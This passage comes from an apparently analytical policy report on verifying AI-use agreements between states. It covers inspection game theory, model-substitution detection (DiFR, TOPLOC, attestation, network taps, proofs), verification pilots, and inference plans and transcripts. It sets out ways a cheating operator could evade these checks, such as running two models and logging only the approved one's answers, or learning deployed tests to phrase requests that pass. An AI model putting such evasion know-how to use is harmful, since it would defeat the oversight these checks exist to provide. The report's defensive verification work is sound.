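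| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who know of a violation and will report it | Unlikely |
| Interviews with staff | Staff who know of a violation and cannot hide it | Unlikely |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Unlikely |

If the six layers were independent and each had an even chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it less than 2 percent of the time. But if the three hardware layers always failed together, and so did the three that depend on people, the six would be equivalent to two layers and would miss the violation 25 percent of the time.

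The claim that the layers are independent is most convincing when comparing those that rely on hardware with those that rely on people. A fault in a power meter does not cause an engineer to report a violation, so an alarm from the meter and a report from the engineer are worth nearly as much as two independent alarms. Layers within each group share more weaknesses. The network devices and the power sensors both need a secure cluster to analyse their data, so a state that corrupted the cluster could defeat both. Errors in the records of where chips had gone would weaken all the hardware layers. The three layers that rely on people could also fail together. If a dozen loyal officers ran a forbidden system, there might be no whistleblower, nobody else worth interviewing and few people for a foreign agency to recruit.

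Several false alarms can also share a single cause. An unusual but permitted computing job might look suspicious in both network traffic and power readings. One rumour might reach an interviewer, a whistleblower office and a foreign intelligence service. A government that counted these as separate confirmations would become too confident that a violation had occurred.

The number of usable layers also depends on when the agreement is signed and which violation states are trying to detect. Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress, so an agreement signed now would rely mostly on the layers that depend on people. Those layers are less useful for detecting a small deployment because few people need to know about it, and its power use could fall within the sensors' margin of error. That leaves only the chip features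 and the network devices, neither of which is ready.

Even good evidence for each claim can leave considerable doubt that all of them are true. Baker and colleagues mention 90 percent confidence as a level a verifying state might consider sufficient. But if the state were 90 percent confident of each of the four claims, and the doubts were unrelated, it would be only 66 percent confident that all four were true. To reach 90 percent overall, it would need about 97 percent for each.

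### When cheating does not pay

Deterrence can work with far less certainty than this. Game theorists have studied the question since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on inspections, according to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004). An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector and an inspected party that may benefit from breaking the rules.

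Suppose a state gains g if it cheats undetected and loses L if the verifying state catches it, with both measured against what it gets by complying. If the chance of detection is D, cheating brings an average of (1 − D)g − DL. This is negative, and cheating is a bad bet, when:

D > g/(g + L)

If a state gains 4 from undetected cheating and loses 6 when caught, it breaks even when the chance of detection is 4/10, or 40 percent. At a 30 percent chance of detection, cheating is worth 1 on average, and at 50 percent it is worth −1. Inspectors who missed half of all violations would therefore still deter this state.

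The threshold rises quickly as the gain grows. If the gain were 54 and the loss still 6, the verifying state would need more than a 90 percent chance of detection. The gain could be that large if the forbidden use was expected to win a war, or if, as Daley considers possible, a large enough lead in AI brought a lasting advantage. The threshold also relies on guesses, since the verifying state cannot observe how much another government values the gain. The loss deters only if the other government expects to suffer it, which depends on how states respond to violations.

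False alarms weaken deterrence because a state that may be punished even if it complies has less to lose by cheating. Suppose, in Avenhaus's model, that inspectors falsely accuse a compliant state 10 percent of the time, and that a false accusation leaves the state 6 units worse off, the same as a true one. The threshold then rises from 40 to 46 percent.

The best verification system may give ambiguous evidence. American officials wanted unambiguous evidence of Soviet conduct, but *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) uses a simple model to argue that a more ambiguous system can both deter better and avoid more false alarms. The example illustrates the claim about deterrence. A system that never raised a false alarm but caught only 30 percent of violations would not deter the state in the example. The system with 90 percent detection and 10 percent false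 alarms could deter it, even though most of its alarms would be false, provided the verifying state followed them up well enough to identify the real violations.

### Why harsher penalties may not reduce cheating

According to the formula, a larger loss makes cheating less attractive at any given chance of detection. But the verifying state chooses how often to inspect, and inspections cost money and reduce goodwill. If it expects the other side to comply, it would rather not inspect.

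Suppose one state chooses whether to comply and the other whether to inspect, neither knowing the other's choice, and inspections always detect violations. If the inspected state always complied, the verifying state would stop inspecting. Cheating would then become worthwhile, which would make inspections worthwhile again. So in the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, both sides act unpredictably.

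In that equilibrium, each side's behaviour leaves the other indifferent between its two options. By the formula above, the inspected state is indifferent when the chance of inspection is 40 percent. Suppose an inspection costs the verifying state 1 unit and prevents the 5 units of damage that an undetected violation would do. The verifying state is indifferent when the chance of cheating times 5 equals 1, so the inspected state cheats 20 percent of the time.

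If the penalty doubles from 6 to 12, the inspected state becomes indifferent at a lower inspection rate, 4/16 or 25 percent, and the verifying state reduces its inspections to match. But cheating stays at 20 percent, because that figure depends only on the verifying state's costs and benefits, which have not changed. Halving the cost of an inspection, by contrast, would reduce cheating to 10 percent.

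Avenhaus finds the same thing in a version where the harm to the inspector comes from false alarms. The equilibrium rate of cheating depends on how common false alarms are, how much they hurt the inspector, the chance of detection, and how much the inspector gains by catching a violation. It does not depend on the violator's penalty. A harsher penalty could therefore increase cheating if it also hurt the state imposing it, as trade sanctions often do, because that state would gain less by catching a violation.

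Penalties do matter when the inspector collects them. In Avenhaus's example, the Munich transport system, a higher fine makes ticket inspections more worthwhile and so reduces fare-dodging in equilibrium. A treaty that made violators compensate the verifying state might have a similar effect, but it would also give that state a reason to make false accusations.

### Committing to inspections in advance

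The verifying state can do better by announcing how often it will inspect, provided the other state believes it. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. In the example, a commitment to inspect slightly more than 40 percent of the time makes cheating worse than complying on average, so the other state complies. The verifying state's expected loss falls to about 0.4, from 1 when both sides moved at once, and the inspected state is no worse off. A larger penalty now helps the verifying state too, because doubling it lowers the inspection rate needed from about 40 percent to about 25 percent. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) applies the same principle to inspections over time with possible false alarms, and finds that the inspected party follows the rules under reasonable assumptions.

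A commitment to carry out inspections soon looks wasteful if it succeeds. After several years without a violation, a finance ministry may question the expense, but if inspections stop, states will again have an incentive to cheat. The parties could make the commitment more credible by writing the inspection rate into the agreement, or by assigning inspections to a body with its own budget and choosing the sites by lottery.

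A fixed quota creates another problem, because the inspected state can count the inspections and wait to cheat until they run out. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a formula for this situation that can be used to compare the two numbers from 1963. Suppose the year is divided into months, the state plans one violation, the penalty is one and a half times the gain, as in the example, and an inspection catches any violation in the same month. With three inspections, cheating would bring the state about 47 percent of the full gain on average. With seven, it would bring about 4 percent.

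This shows how much difference four visits can make, but it does not prove that Washington was right, because the 1963 inspections would have followed suspicious tremors instead of a monthly lottery. Von Stengel finds that even if the inspector commits to its schedule, the other side complies only as long as some inspections remain. The multi-year quota that the neutral countries suggested would have allowed more flexibility, but using it up early would have left a long period without inspections. Automated checks of AI logs could avoid this problem because they need not run out.

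### Deterring a violation and stopping one

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows how much more monitoring a state needs if it wants to stop violations as well as deter them. Gan models an agreement between two countries to pause the development of advanced AI. The pause limits training, but the reasoning about time also applies to limits on use. In the model, the country that is behind needs 12 months to overtake the leader if it secretly resumes work, so the leader must detect the violation within that time to keep its position.

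In Gan's example, secret work is worth 0.7 more than complying if it goes undetected and 1.5 less if it is caught. The deterrence threshold is therefore a detection probability of 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. Monitoring that would take 31 months on average to discover a violation is enough to reach it. But if the other country cheated anyway, perhaps because it valued the prize more than the leader had assumed, it would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that figure to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country in the example would pay for.

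The time available for detection also shrinks because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. A secret project started after one year needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one started after two years needs 5.7. Deterrence requires more and more monitoring, which after almost 19 months costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. Gan's payoffs are illustrative assumptions, so the dates are not forecasts. But a standard of detection that was adequate when two states signed an agreement may become inadequate even if both comply and the inspectors work as well as before.

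If a state violates restrictions on use, other states may have almost no time to respond. An AI-run cyberattack could be over before anyone read the logs, and the logs could help deter the next attack only by making punishment more likely. To prevent an attack, the verifying state would have to detect the preparations, such as an operator loading an unapproved model.

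## Checking which model is running

Many restrictions on AI use depend on the system in service being the one that passed the agreed tests, but an operator can swap models by loading a different file.

Suppose two states agree that their government agencies will use only models that have passed a joint safety test. One state submits a model that passes, then trains a copy a little further until the copy stops refusing dangerous requests. It gives the copy to its agencies and shows inspectors the approved model. Companies can cheat in a similar way. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) mentions "fairwashing", in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and gives its users a biased one. Researchers designed most of the available checks with companies in mind, and cheating by a state is harder to detect.

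### Testing the service as a customer

The verifying state can begin without anyone's permission by sending questions to a public service. One answer proves little, because a model chooses its words partly at random and may answer differently each time. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore uses the same prompts to collect many answers from both the service and a reference copy of the model, then applies a statistical test of whether the two samples could have come from the same source.

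Their best test cuts each answer to a fixed length, such as 50 tokens. It measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the service and the reference model is then:

(average similarity of two reference answers) + (average similarity of two service answers) − 2 × (average similarity of a reference answer and a service answer)

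If two answers from the same source agree at 20 positions on average, and two from different sources agree at 16, the distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 16 = 8. If the service is running the reference model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. To see how large the distance can get by chance, the testers repeatedly draw both samples from the reference model. In their simulations, they set the threshold so that a service running the reference model would fail 5 percent of the time.

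With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected altered models 77.4 percent of the time in the median case. The alterations included hidden watermarks and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. The test was much weaker when quantization reduced precision only slightly. It also detected more than half of the copies that Gao and colleagues had trained further on a thousand examples, even after a single pass through the examples, and even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This is encouraging for the case of the two states, where the modified copy has also been trained further.

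Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of no more than a dollar per audit. Eleven of the services gave answers that differed from those produced by the weights Meta had published.

The audits were possible because anyone can download Llama and generate reference answers. If the weights are secret, only their owner can do so. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) partly gets around this for companies that resell access to well-known models, by comparing their answers with those of the official service. One reseller's "GPT-5", for example, gave statistically different answers. But when the owner of the weights is the suspect, its official service isn't an independent reference. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that an outsider can then only compare a service's answers with its past ones,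 which shows whether the service has changed. Inspectors could save answers during the joint safety test to use as the baseline for this comparison.

These tests would not catch the state in the example, because its agencies use a private system that foreigners cannot query. An operator that recognised the inspectors' accounts could even run both models behind one public address. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that passing covers only the sampled answers and does not certify that the service is honest.

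### Committing to the model and to each exchange

Checking a private system takes records that only its operator can supply, and the operator must not be able to rewrite them later. Cryptographers use a commitment for this purpose. It is a short code, usually a hash, that fixes a piece of data without revealing it, so that any later change shows. A check based on commitments could work as follows:

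1. When the model passes the safety test, the inspected state gives the verifying state a commitment to its weights.
2. The operator logs every exchange, including the request, the answer and the settings, and regularly hands over a commitment to the log.
3. The verifying state later picks some of the logged exchanges at random.
4. The operator loads the approved weights and the chosen exchanges onto hardware that both states trust. The hardware confirms that they match the commitments, re-runs the model and reports whether it could have produced the logged answers.

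Re-running logged work in this way is called recomputation. The operator has to commit to the log before it knows which exchanges the verifying state will pick. One commitment can cover the whole log. The operator hashes each exchange, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one code is left. To prove that a particular exchange was in a log of a million, the operator needs to show only about 20 of the intermediate codes.

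Checking an answer by recomputation is faster than generating it, because a model generates tokens one at a time but can process a finished answer all at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at three to five times and the cost at a few dollars per million tokens. At that price, re-running 3,000 exchanges of 500 tokens each would cost less than about ten dollars. By the sampling formula given earlier, that many checks would probably catch a violator who used the wrong model in one of every thousand exchanges.

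If the operator in the example logs the modified copy's answers, recomputation can detect them. But the operator could also run both models on every request, log the approved model's answer and send the agency the other one. Every logged exchange would then pass recomputation. Because recomputation checks only the log, the verifying state also needs evidence that the log contains what the agencies received.

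### Why honest reruns differ

Recomputation is complicated because the same model does not always give exactly the same result for the same input, even without deliberate randomness. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers ran one prompt 1,000 times through the same large model, always taking the token the model ranked highest, and got 80 different answers.

Rounding can make the same model give different answers to the same prompt. Chips keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, if a chip that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back down to 1,000, and adding another 4 has no effect either. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010. The order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many other users' requests the chip is handling.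 Tiny differences build up over billions of operations until one changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. After that, the two answers may diverge completely.

Engineers can remove most of this variation by using the same type of hardware and software that always adds numbers in the same order. The checker can then demand an exact match. An agreement could require such software. Otherwise, the checker must distinguish differences caused by rounding from those caused by a different model, while keeping the allowed differences small enough to make cheating hard to conceal.

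### Comparing the tokens

DiFR makes the checker repeat the operator's random choices as well as its calculations. A model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a random-number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called a seed. If ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is the noise and T is a setting for how random the answers should be, the total is:

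z = ℓ + T × g

A checker with the same weights and the same seed should get nearly the same totals. For each token in the logged answer, it calculates how far that token's total falls below the highest. Suppose the checker's totals are 7.31 for "river", 7.30 for "stream" and 4.20 for "canal". The gap is zero if the log has "river" and 0.01 if it has "stream", which rounding could explain. If the log has "canal", the gap is 3.11, too large for rounding to explain. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. Karvonen and colleagues set the threshold by measuring the gaps that honest runs produce, including runs on different kinds of chips.

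In the DiFR experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly when the operator was honest. The method separated honest answers almost perfectly from those of a heavily quantized model within 300 tokens. Subtler changes usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. With the largest model tested, which has 30 billion weights, a small change in randomness was hard to detect when the operator and the checker used different chips. Using the same chips solved the problem.

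The tests did not include copies that someone had trained further. The modified copy in the example might choose almost the same tokens as the approved model when an official asks it to summarise a report. When an official asks for something dangerous, the approved model would refuse and the copy would comply, so the gaps should be large from the first few words. A checker that averaged over thousands of exchanges could miss a few such exchanges, which is a reason to score each one separately as well. The seed has to come from a source the operator cannot control, or the operator could search for a seed that makes a forbidden answer look more plausible.

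An outsider can already use DiFR on a service that offers an open-weight model, by asking for answers with the randomness turned off. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could run the right model for those requests only.

### Comparing the model's internal values

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. Activations contain much more information than the tokens do, but they take up a lot of space. Storing only the last layer's activations for 100,000 long exchanges with a large model would take 6.7 terabytes.

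TOPLOC saves space by keeping only the largest activations, which rounding affects least. The operator records the 128 largest values once every 32 tokens and packs them into 258 bytes. The checker runs the logged exchange through the approved model and compares the resulting values with the record. In one of several tests, an answer fails if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size.

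That threshold left a wide margin. Honest runs on different chips and software never produced more than 28 mismatches, while a different model produced at least 125. TOPLOC also detected a hidden instruction in the prompt to praise tacos in every answer, which changed at least 67 exponents. However, Ong and colleagues concede that slight further training is significantly harder to detect.

TOPLOC also cannot show that the approved model generated the text in the log. It shows only that the recorded activations match those the model computes when it processes that text. As Karvonen and colleagues explain, a cheater could produce the text another way, then run it through the approved model and record activations that match perfectly. They recommend combining an activation check, which can reveal heavy quantization within two tokens, with a seeded check of the tokens, so the state in the example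 would have to defeat both.

### Where the rerun takes place

The inspected state will worry about theft, because the hardware for recomputation has to hold its model's weights and some of its agencies' requests. The verifying state will worry about false results. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters of chips that both sides can physically secure, but nobody has yet built one for this purpose.

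*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that keeps the weights in the operator's own building. The model's layers are divided into blocks, and the operator commits to the values that pass from one block to the next. The client later picks blocks at random. A trusted execution environment, which is a protected area inside an ordinary processor, re-runs each chosen block and reports only whether the result matches, to within rounding error. The environment never has to hold the whole model. The design assumes that the operator cannot break into the environment, and the paper does not cover such attacks.

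### Attestation by chips

Protected hardware can also report directly which model it has loaded. Some AI chips contain a secret key that the manufacturer controls. When the system starts, it computes a hash of the software and the model, and the chip signs the result to produce an attestation. The verifying state checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with its commitment to the approved model.

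Attestation adds little overhead and reveals almost nothing. Zhou and colleagues report that the protected mode of Nvidia's Hopper chips slows most requests by less than 7 percent, and slows larger models even less. However, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, finds current versions generally impractical for models that fill several terabytes of memory.

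Trusting an attestation requires trusting the company that made the chip. To check an American data centre full of Nvidia chips, China would have to trust an American company that the US government might be able to pressure. The United States would have the same problem with Chinese chips in China. The inspected state also possesses the chips, and today's designs offer limited protection against a skilled attacker who can open the case. The workshop summary concludes that attestations from a data centre controlled by a hostile state are unlikely to be enough on their own.

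In the example, attestation would catch an operator who loaded the modified copy onto a chip that had to report. To avoid detection, the state would have to forge a report or run the copy on chips outside the scheme.

### Network taps

A network tap is a device on a cable that copies or fingerprints whatever passes through. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes putting a tap on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The taps could supply evidence that recomputation lacks, because if an agency received one answer while the log contained another, the fingerprint from the cable would not match the log. The operator would have to either log the modified copy's real answers, and risk exposure by recomputation, or deliver them by a route without a tap.

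Officials working inside the building would be one such route. Hidden messages would be another, because people can write anything in a request and the design does not limit what they might conceal there. Taps at the edge of the building make it harder to get the results of forbidden work out, but they do not stop the work itself.

Other taps could sit on the cables between chips. Operators split a large model across many chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. A checker with the approved weights could recompute what the chips should have sent one another and compare it with the recording. A modified copy would produce slightly different numbers even when its final answer was the same, so these taps would provide much more evidence than a log of answers. But a model small enough to run on one chip would produce no such traffic. Baker and colleagues think that engineers could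 add some versions of these taps to existing chips, while the strongest would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. They list as an open problem how to show from a recording that a cluster did only the work its operator declared.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Every method described so far requires someone to trust hardware or to hold the weights. A zero-knowledge proof, a form of the cryptographic proof discussed earlier, avoids both. It would show, without revealing the weights, that the operator has weights that match the commitment and that those weights produce a given answer from a given request.

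The obstacle has been the time needed to produce a proof. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that the most efficient earlier system took 71 to 93 times as long to prove a computation as a commercial system takes to read the same text. This is far less than the slowdown of about 500,000 times that Baker and colleagues calculated from older work. The earlier systems also replaced the model being checked with a version that used only whole numbers. An honest operator whose real service rounded differently might therefore be unable to produce a valid proof.

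Song's system does not change the service. The operator commits to the values that arise during the computation, and a program picks pieces of the computation at random and proves that each is correct to within normal rounding error. In tests on five models, it rejected no honestly computed pieces. One proof for a very small model, with 0.6 billion weights, took 450 seconds on a graphics chip, and an ordinary processor can check a proof of that size in about 10 milliseconds. A trillion-weight model is more than a thousand times larger, so proving every answer from one is still impractical, although proving a small random sample might be practical. Song has not yet proved that this version hides the weights completely.

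The default settings also let an operator get almost half of the computation, or almost half of the tokens, wrong in every answer and still pass. Song chose these settings because a company that secretly uses a cheaper model usually does so for the entire answer, but a state might need to change only a few words. Reducing the tolerance to 10 percent makes a proof about 6.6 times as expensive.

### Faster and weaker proofs

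Two other designs from 2026 are much faster because they prove less. In the protocol of Anchuri and colleagues, the operator commits to all the activations behind an answer. The client picks a random part of the output and works back to the input, checking one value per layer against the values that should have produced it. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes. In experiments with an image classifier and a language model with 7 billion weights, the check never missed a model that behaved very differently. There is no such assurance for a model that behaves almost the same, as the modified copy does on most requests. The check also reveals some of the model's internal values.

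In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) arrange the activations in a grid and commit to them with a polynomial, which a client can check at chosen points without a powerful chip. For LLaMA2, this added 0.97 percent to the operator's time, and checking took the client 0.12 percent of the time needed to run the model. A trusted party must generate secret numbers at the start and keep them hidden. Anyone who had these numbers could forge proofs, so rival states would have to generate them jointly or find a third party that both trusted. Baser and colleagues also caution that the checks do not establish where the committed values came from.

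### Costs, secrets and trust

The figures below come from different models and chips, so they show orders of magnitude at best.

| Method | Cost | What the inspected state reveals | Whom or what the verifying state must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Less than $1 per audit | Ordinary answers, but the tester needs reference weights | The source of the reference weights |
| Recomputation with DiFR | Re-running a sample | Weights and sampled exchanges, to the checking hardware | The checking hardware, the source of the seeds and the completeness of the log |
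| Recomputation with TOPLOC | 0.26 milliseconds and 8 bytes per token, plus re-running a sample | The same, plus some activations | The checking hardware and the completeness of the log |
| Attestation | Usually less than 7 percent | A hash of the software and model | The chip's manufacturer and the chip's physical security |
| Network taps | No reliable figure yet | Network traffic or fingerprints of it | The taps, their installation and the cluster that analyses the data |
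| TensorCommitments | 0.97 percent for the operator | Committed activations at the points checked | Whoever generated the secret numbers |
| Lightweight proofs | Milliseconds per answer | Some internal values | The assumption that different models compute differently inside |
| FlashProve-Next | 450 seconds per proof for a very small model | Almost nothing, in the full design | The mathematics and the checking software |

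No method does well in every column. Recomputation seems the best candidate for an early agreement, because it takes little computation and does not depend on the chip's manufacturer. Its main drawback is political, since the inspected state has to place its weights on a machine that a rival has helped to secure. A government that refused could offer attestation, which its rival would have less reason to believe, or wait for zero-knowledge proofs to become faster. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that real-time proofs for the leading models look increasingly plausible in the coming years.

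### When the cheat is a state

Companies that substitute a model usually do so to save money, and many verification designs rely on this motive. Song's proofs, for example, show that the operator has a valid computation for an answer, but not that a particular chip performed it when the answer was produced. An operator could therefore run the approved computation afterwards, just to produce the proof. Song observes that this costs at least as much as honest service, so a company would gain nothing. However, a state with a military reason to cheat might be willing to pay for both computations.

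A bank that buys answers from an AI company wants to know if they came from the wrong model, and it can check each answer against its proof. In the example, however, the users are government agencies that know about the modified copy and want to use it, so they will not complain and may help falsify the log. The verifying state therefore needs evidence from a place that neither the operator nor the users control, such as a tap on the cable between them.

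Experiments on commercial fraud also focus on cheaper models, such as small or heavily quantized ones. A copy with a little extra training costs as much to run as the original and may behave differently only on rare requests. Gao and colleagues had some success detecting such copies, but only by querying them freely, which the inspected state would not allow. More experiments with recomputation on lightly modified models would show whether DiFR's thresholds are tight enough to catch them.

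Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences for commercial AI services and found that customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider without the provider's cooperation. Unlike customers, states can require that cooperation in an agreement and treat a refusal as a violation.

Combining methods would leave the state in the example few easy ways to keep using the modified copy. If it had committed to the approved weights and used seeds it could not choose, and if taps covered every link out of the data centre, the answers leaving on those links would have to match the log. Random recomputation would then test whether the approved model had produced them. The state would have to tamper with the equipment, have its officials work inside the building, or run the copy on undeclared chips.

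### The Amodo and Lucid pilots

Two small companies are trying to turn these methods into working systems. One of them, the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published after an appeal by AI company employees in July 2026. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, which is close to the combination that the example calls for. Amodo does not appear to have published any results from it. A related study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), whose author thanks an Amodo employee, checks workloads by measuring the electric current that chips draw instead of by recomputation.

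Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project inside a government-funded research institute. The start-up is equipping two servers of eight Nvidia H100 chips each to check where computing takes place, how the operator uses it and which model is loaded. To check the model, it relies on attestation at first and also plans to build prototypes for recomputation. Another device compares the signals with a signed description of the declared work. The system records measurements of network traffic and never copies the traffic in full.

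The institute's red team, a group of specialists who try to defeat the system, writes its own test plan, which Lucid does not see in advance. The team will try to forge attestations, falsify power readings, hide network traffic and physically tamper with the machines. Lucid has promised to publish the results even if the system fails, under rules agreed before the tests begin, but no results seem to be available yet. The project is due to run for 18 months. Its stated targets include estimating computing work from power use to within 10 percent and detecting chips moved without permission. They do not include a detection rate for substituted models, the most important figure for checking which model is running.

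Independent attacks of this kind are badly needed. Lucid cites a progress report by Amodo, which says that the algorithms for recomputation have advanced a great deal but almost everything else needed for a working system has not. The report rates recomputation server security, tap installation and physical security as behind schedule, and says red-teaming of recomputation has not started. Lucid says its own testbed is not ready for use in a treaty, and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to a data centre with a hundred thousand chips, where inspectors would have to be sure of every tap.

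## Checking what a system is used for and by whom

An operator can run the approved model on declared chips, log every exchange honestly, and still break a restriction on use, because an approved model can help with a forbidden task. To detect such a violation, the verifying state has to know what people asked the model to do, who they were, and often what they did with the answer.

### Why deployment is harder to regulate than development

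Harack and colleagues give four reasons why states will find it harder to regulate the use of AI models than their development. People use models for many purposes, in many places and on many kinds of equipment, so it is hard to write rules that account for every context. Checking use also exposes much more private or secret information than checking training. A small amount of use may be enough to help someone make a biological or cyber weapon, so inspectors may have to examine a large share of all use. Most methods of proving that a given model produced a given answer are many times slower than the model itself.

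Speed looks like a less serious problem than it did in 2025, since recomputing an answer with a method like DiFR takes less time than generating it did. The amount of use that inspectors have to examine is a harder problem. Training a leading model takes weeks or months, but a dangerous conversation may last ten minutes. A random sample would probably miss it, so the parties would have to search nearly everything. That makes the privacy problem worse, because a model's training records mostly concern one company, while the logs of a popular service concern millions of people and perhaps several ministries.

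More computing power and better encryption could ease these three difficulties. They would do little about context.

### The same request from a defender and an attacker

Harack and colleagues illustrate the context problem with the search for software flaws. Suppose someone gives a model the code of a widely used web server and asks for any flaw that would let an outsider take control, and the model finds one. A user at the company that maintains the server will then repair the flaw, while a user at a hostile intelligence service may use it to break into servers. The two transcripts could be identical, so even a checker that understood them perfectly could not tell which user was breaking the rule.

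Negotiators could agree to check who is using a system instead of what it is being used for. Harack and colleagues consider a rule that would limit sensitive requests to specific users on specific deployments, such as security companies that look for flaws in order to fix them. Inspectors would then need to check only whether the account belonged to a listed company. But a listed company may also work for an intelligence service, and one dishonest employee could misuse its account. The two governments would also have to agree on a list, and each would probably suspect the other's security companies of working for the state.

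Another possible check is whether the user had the owner's permission. This works for tests of a live network, because the owner can confirm that it ordered the test, but not for open-source code, which anyone may download and study.

The parties could also regulate what licensed users do with the flaws they find, for example by requiring them to report every serious flaw to the software's maker within 30 days. Inspectors could compare the flaws in the transcripts with the makers' receipts, which would expose an agency that used the declared system to collect flaws and keep them. It would not expose an agency that exploited a flaw before reporting it within the deadline. Governments that keep flaws for their own espionage would also have a strong reason to reject the rule.

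All three substitutes are easier to check than purpose but narrower than a ban on attacks. The best one depends on the use. When a system finds flaws in software, an outsider can at least confirm that they were later reported to the maker. A model that gives advice on military planning leaves no comparable evidence.

### Inference plans and transcripts

Whichever substitute the parties choose, the operator has to declare in advance what it intends to do, so that inspectors can compare the logs with that declaration. Harack and colleagues call the declaration an inference plan. It can identify the model by its hash and list the chips that will run it. It can also specify forbidden topics, how much computing each request may use, and what different classes of user may ask for.

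A ministry's plan might specify one approved model and 64 chips in one building, limit access to the ministry's staff, forbid questions about making weapons, and cap each answer at 50,000 tokens. A security company could have a separate plan that allows it to search for flaws in listed products. Harack and colleagues caution that serving such different kinds of users through a single API may be unwise, because someone with ordinary access might find a way to use the more dangerous capabilities.

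Many models solve harder problems when they can work on them for longer, so a cap on computing limits how difficult a task a user can complete in one request. But a user with 20 accounts could divide the task among them, so a limit per person works only if the operator reliably knows who its users are.

An inference transcript records what actually happened. A full transcript contains everything needed to reproduce the exchange, while a minimal one might contain the model's hash, the input and output tokens, and metadata such as the time and the account. Recomputation and the other methods described above can show that the transcript is genuine, and a program can then compare it with the plan.

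A program can compare hashes, chip serial numbers and token counts without any judgement. Topics are much harder to compare, because a question about how a virus spreads could come from someone designing a vaccine or someone designing a weapon. A short plan that lists only the model and the chips avoids this problem, and Harack and colleagues think it would be enough for a simple rule, such as one that allows only approved models to run. A restriction on tasks needs the longer plan.

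### Checking before, during or after use

The parties can compare the plan with actual use at three points. Checks at these points differ in how quickly they reveal a violation and how much unrelated information they expose.

| Time of the check | Delay in finding a violation | Cost | Exposure of private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | None for a plan that breaks the rules, but users' requests do not exist yet | One review per plan | Low, though the plan may include confidential instructions to the model |
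| During use | Almost none, and the check can block an answer | Extra computing for every request, and slower answers | Requests can stay on the operator's machines |
| After use | From minutes to years, depending on the agreement | Storage and a separate checking facility, less if inspectors take a sample | Transcripts go to the checking facility |

Inspectors can review the plan before a system is used and confirm that the chips will accept only approved code. In a stricter version, the chips stay locked until approval arrives, although Harack and colleagues say that no reliable system of this kind exists yet. Checks before use work well for stopping an unapproved model, but they are a poor way to stop someone from asking a forbidden question.

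During use, a program running next to the model can examine each request and answer, as well as intermediate calculations that are too large to store. It can also withhold an answer, which makes it the only one of the three that could stop a dangerous request from succeeding. But it has to be fast, and the verifying state has to put its tests on the operator's own machines. An operator that extracted the tests could learn how to phrase requests that pass them.

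Checks after use can be slower and more thorough, and the tests can stay in a facility that the operator does not control. If the operator has committed to its transcripts, inspectors could also recheck old ones with a better program. The inspected state may ask for a delay of months or years, so that any secrets in the transcripts are out of date by the time the facility examines them. Harack and colleagues think the verifying state might accept this if the alternative were no agreement.

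Combining these methods seems better than using any one alone. A fast program could block the most obvious violations during use, and a facility trusted by both sides could later examine a random sample in depth. An armed force that refused to let foreign code run alongside its models might still accept the later examination.

### Screening transcripts without reading them

No group of people could read a billion transcripts a day, and the inspected state would not want foreigners to read even a few. Any check on the transcripts' topics therefore depends on classifiers, which are programs, often small AI models, that sort text into categories. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest "inference classifiers" similar to the filters that online companies already use against abuse. They also discuss having an AI system that both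 sides trust carry out parts of the verification. Such a system could make complicated judgements without either side seeing the other's data, but they say this would require favourable developments in AI.

In a confidential version, the operator would encrypt the transcripts and send them to the jointly secured facility. Hardware there would confirm that they matched the operator's earlier commitments, decrypt them in a protected area, run the classifier and delete the text. The verifying state would receive only the number of suspicious transcripts or a pass-or-fail result.

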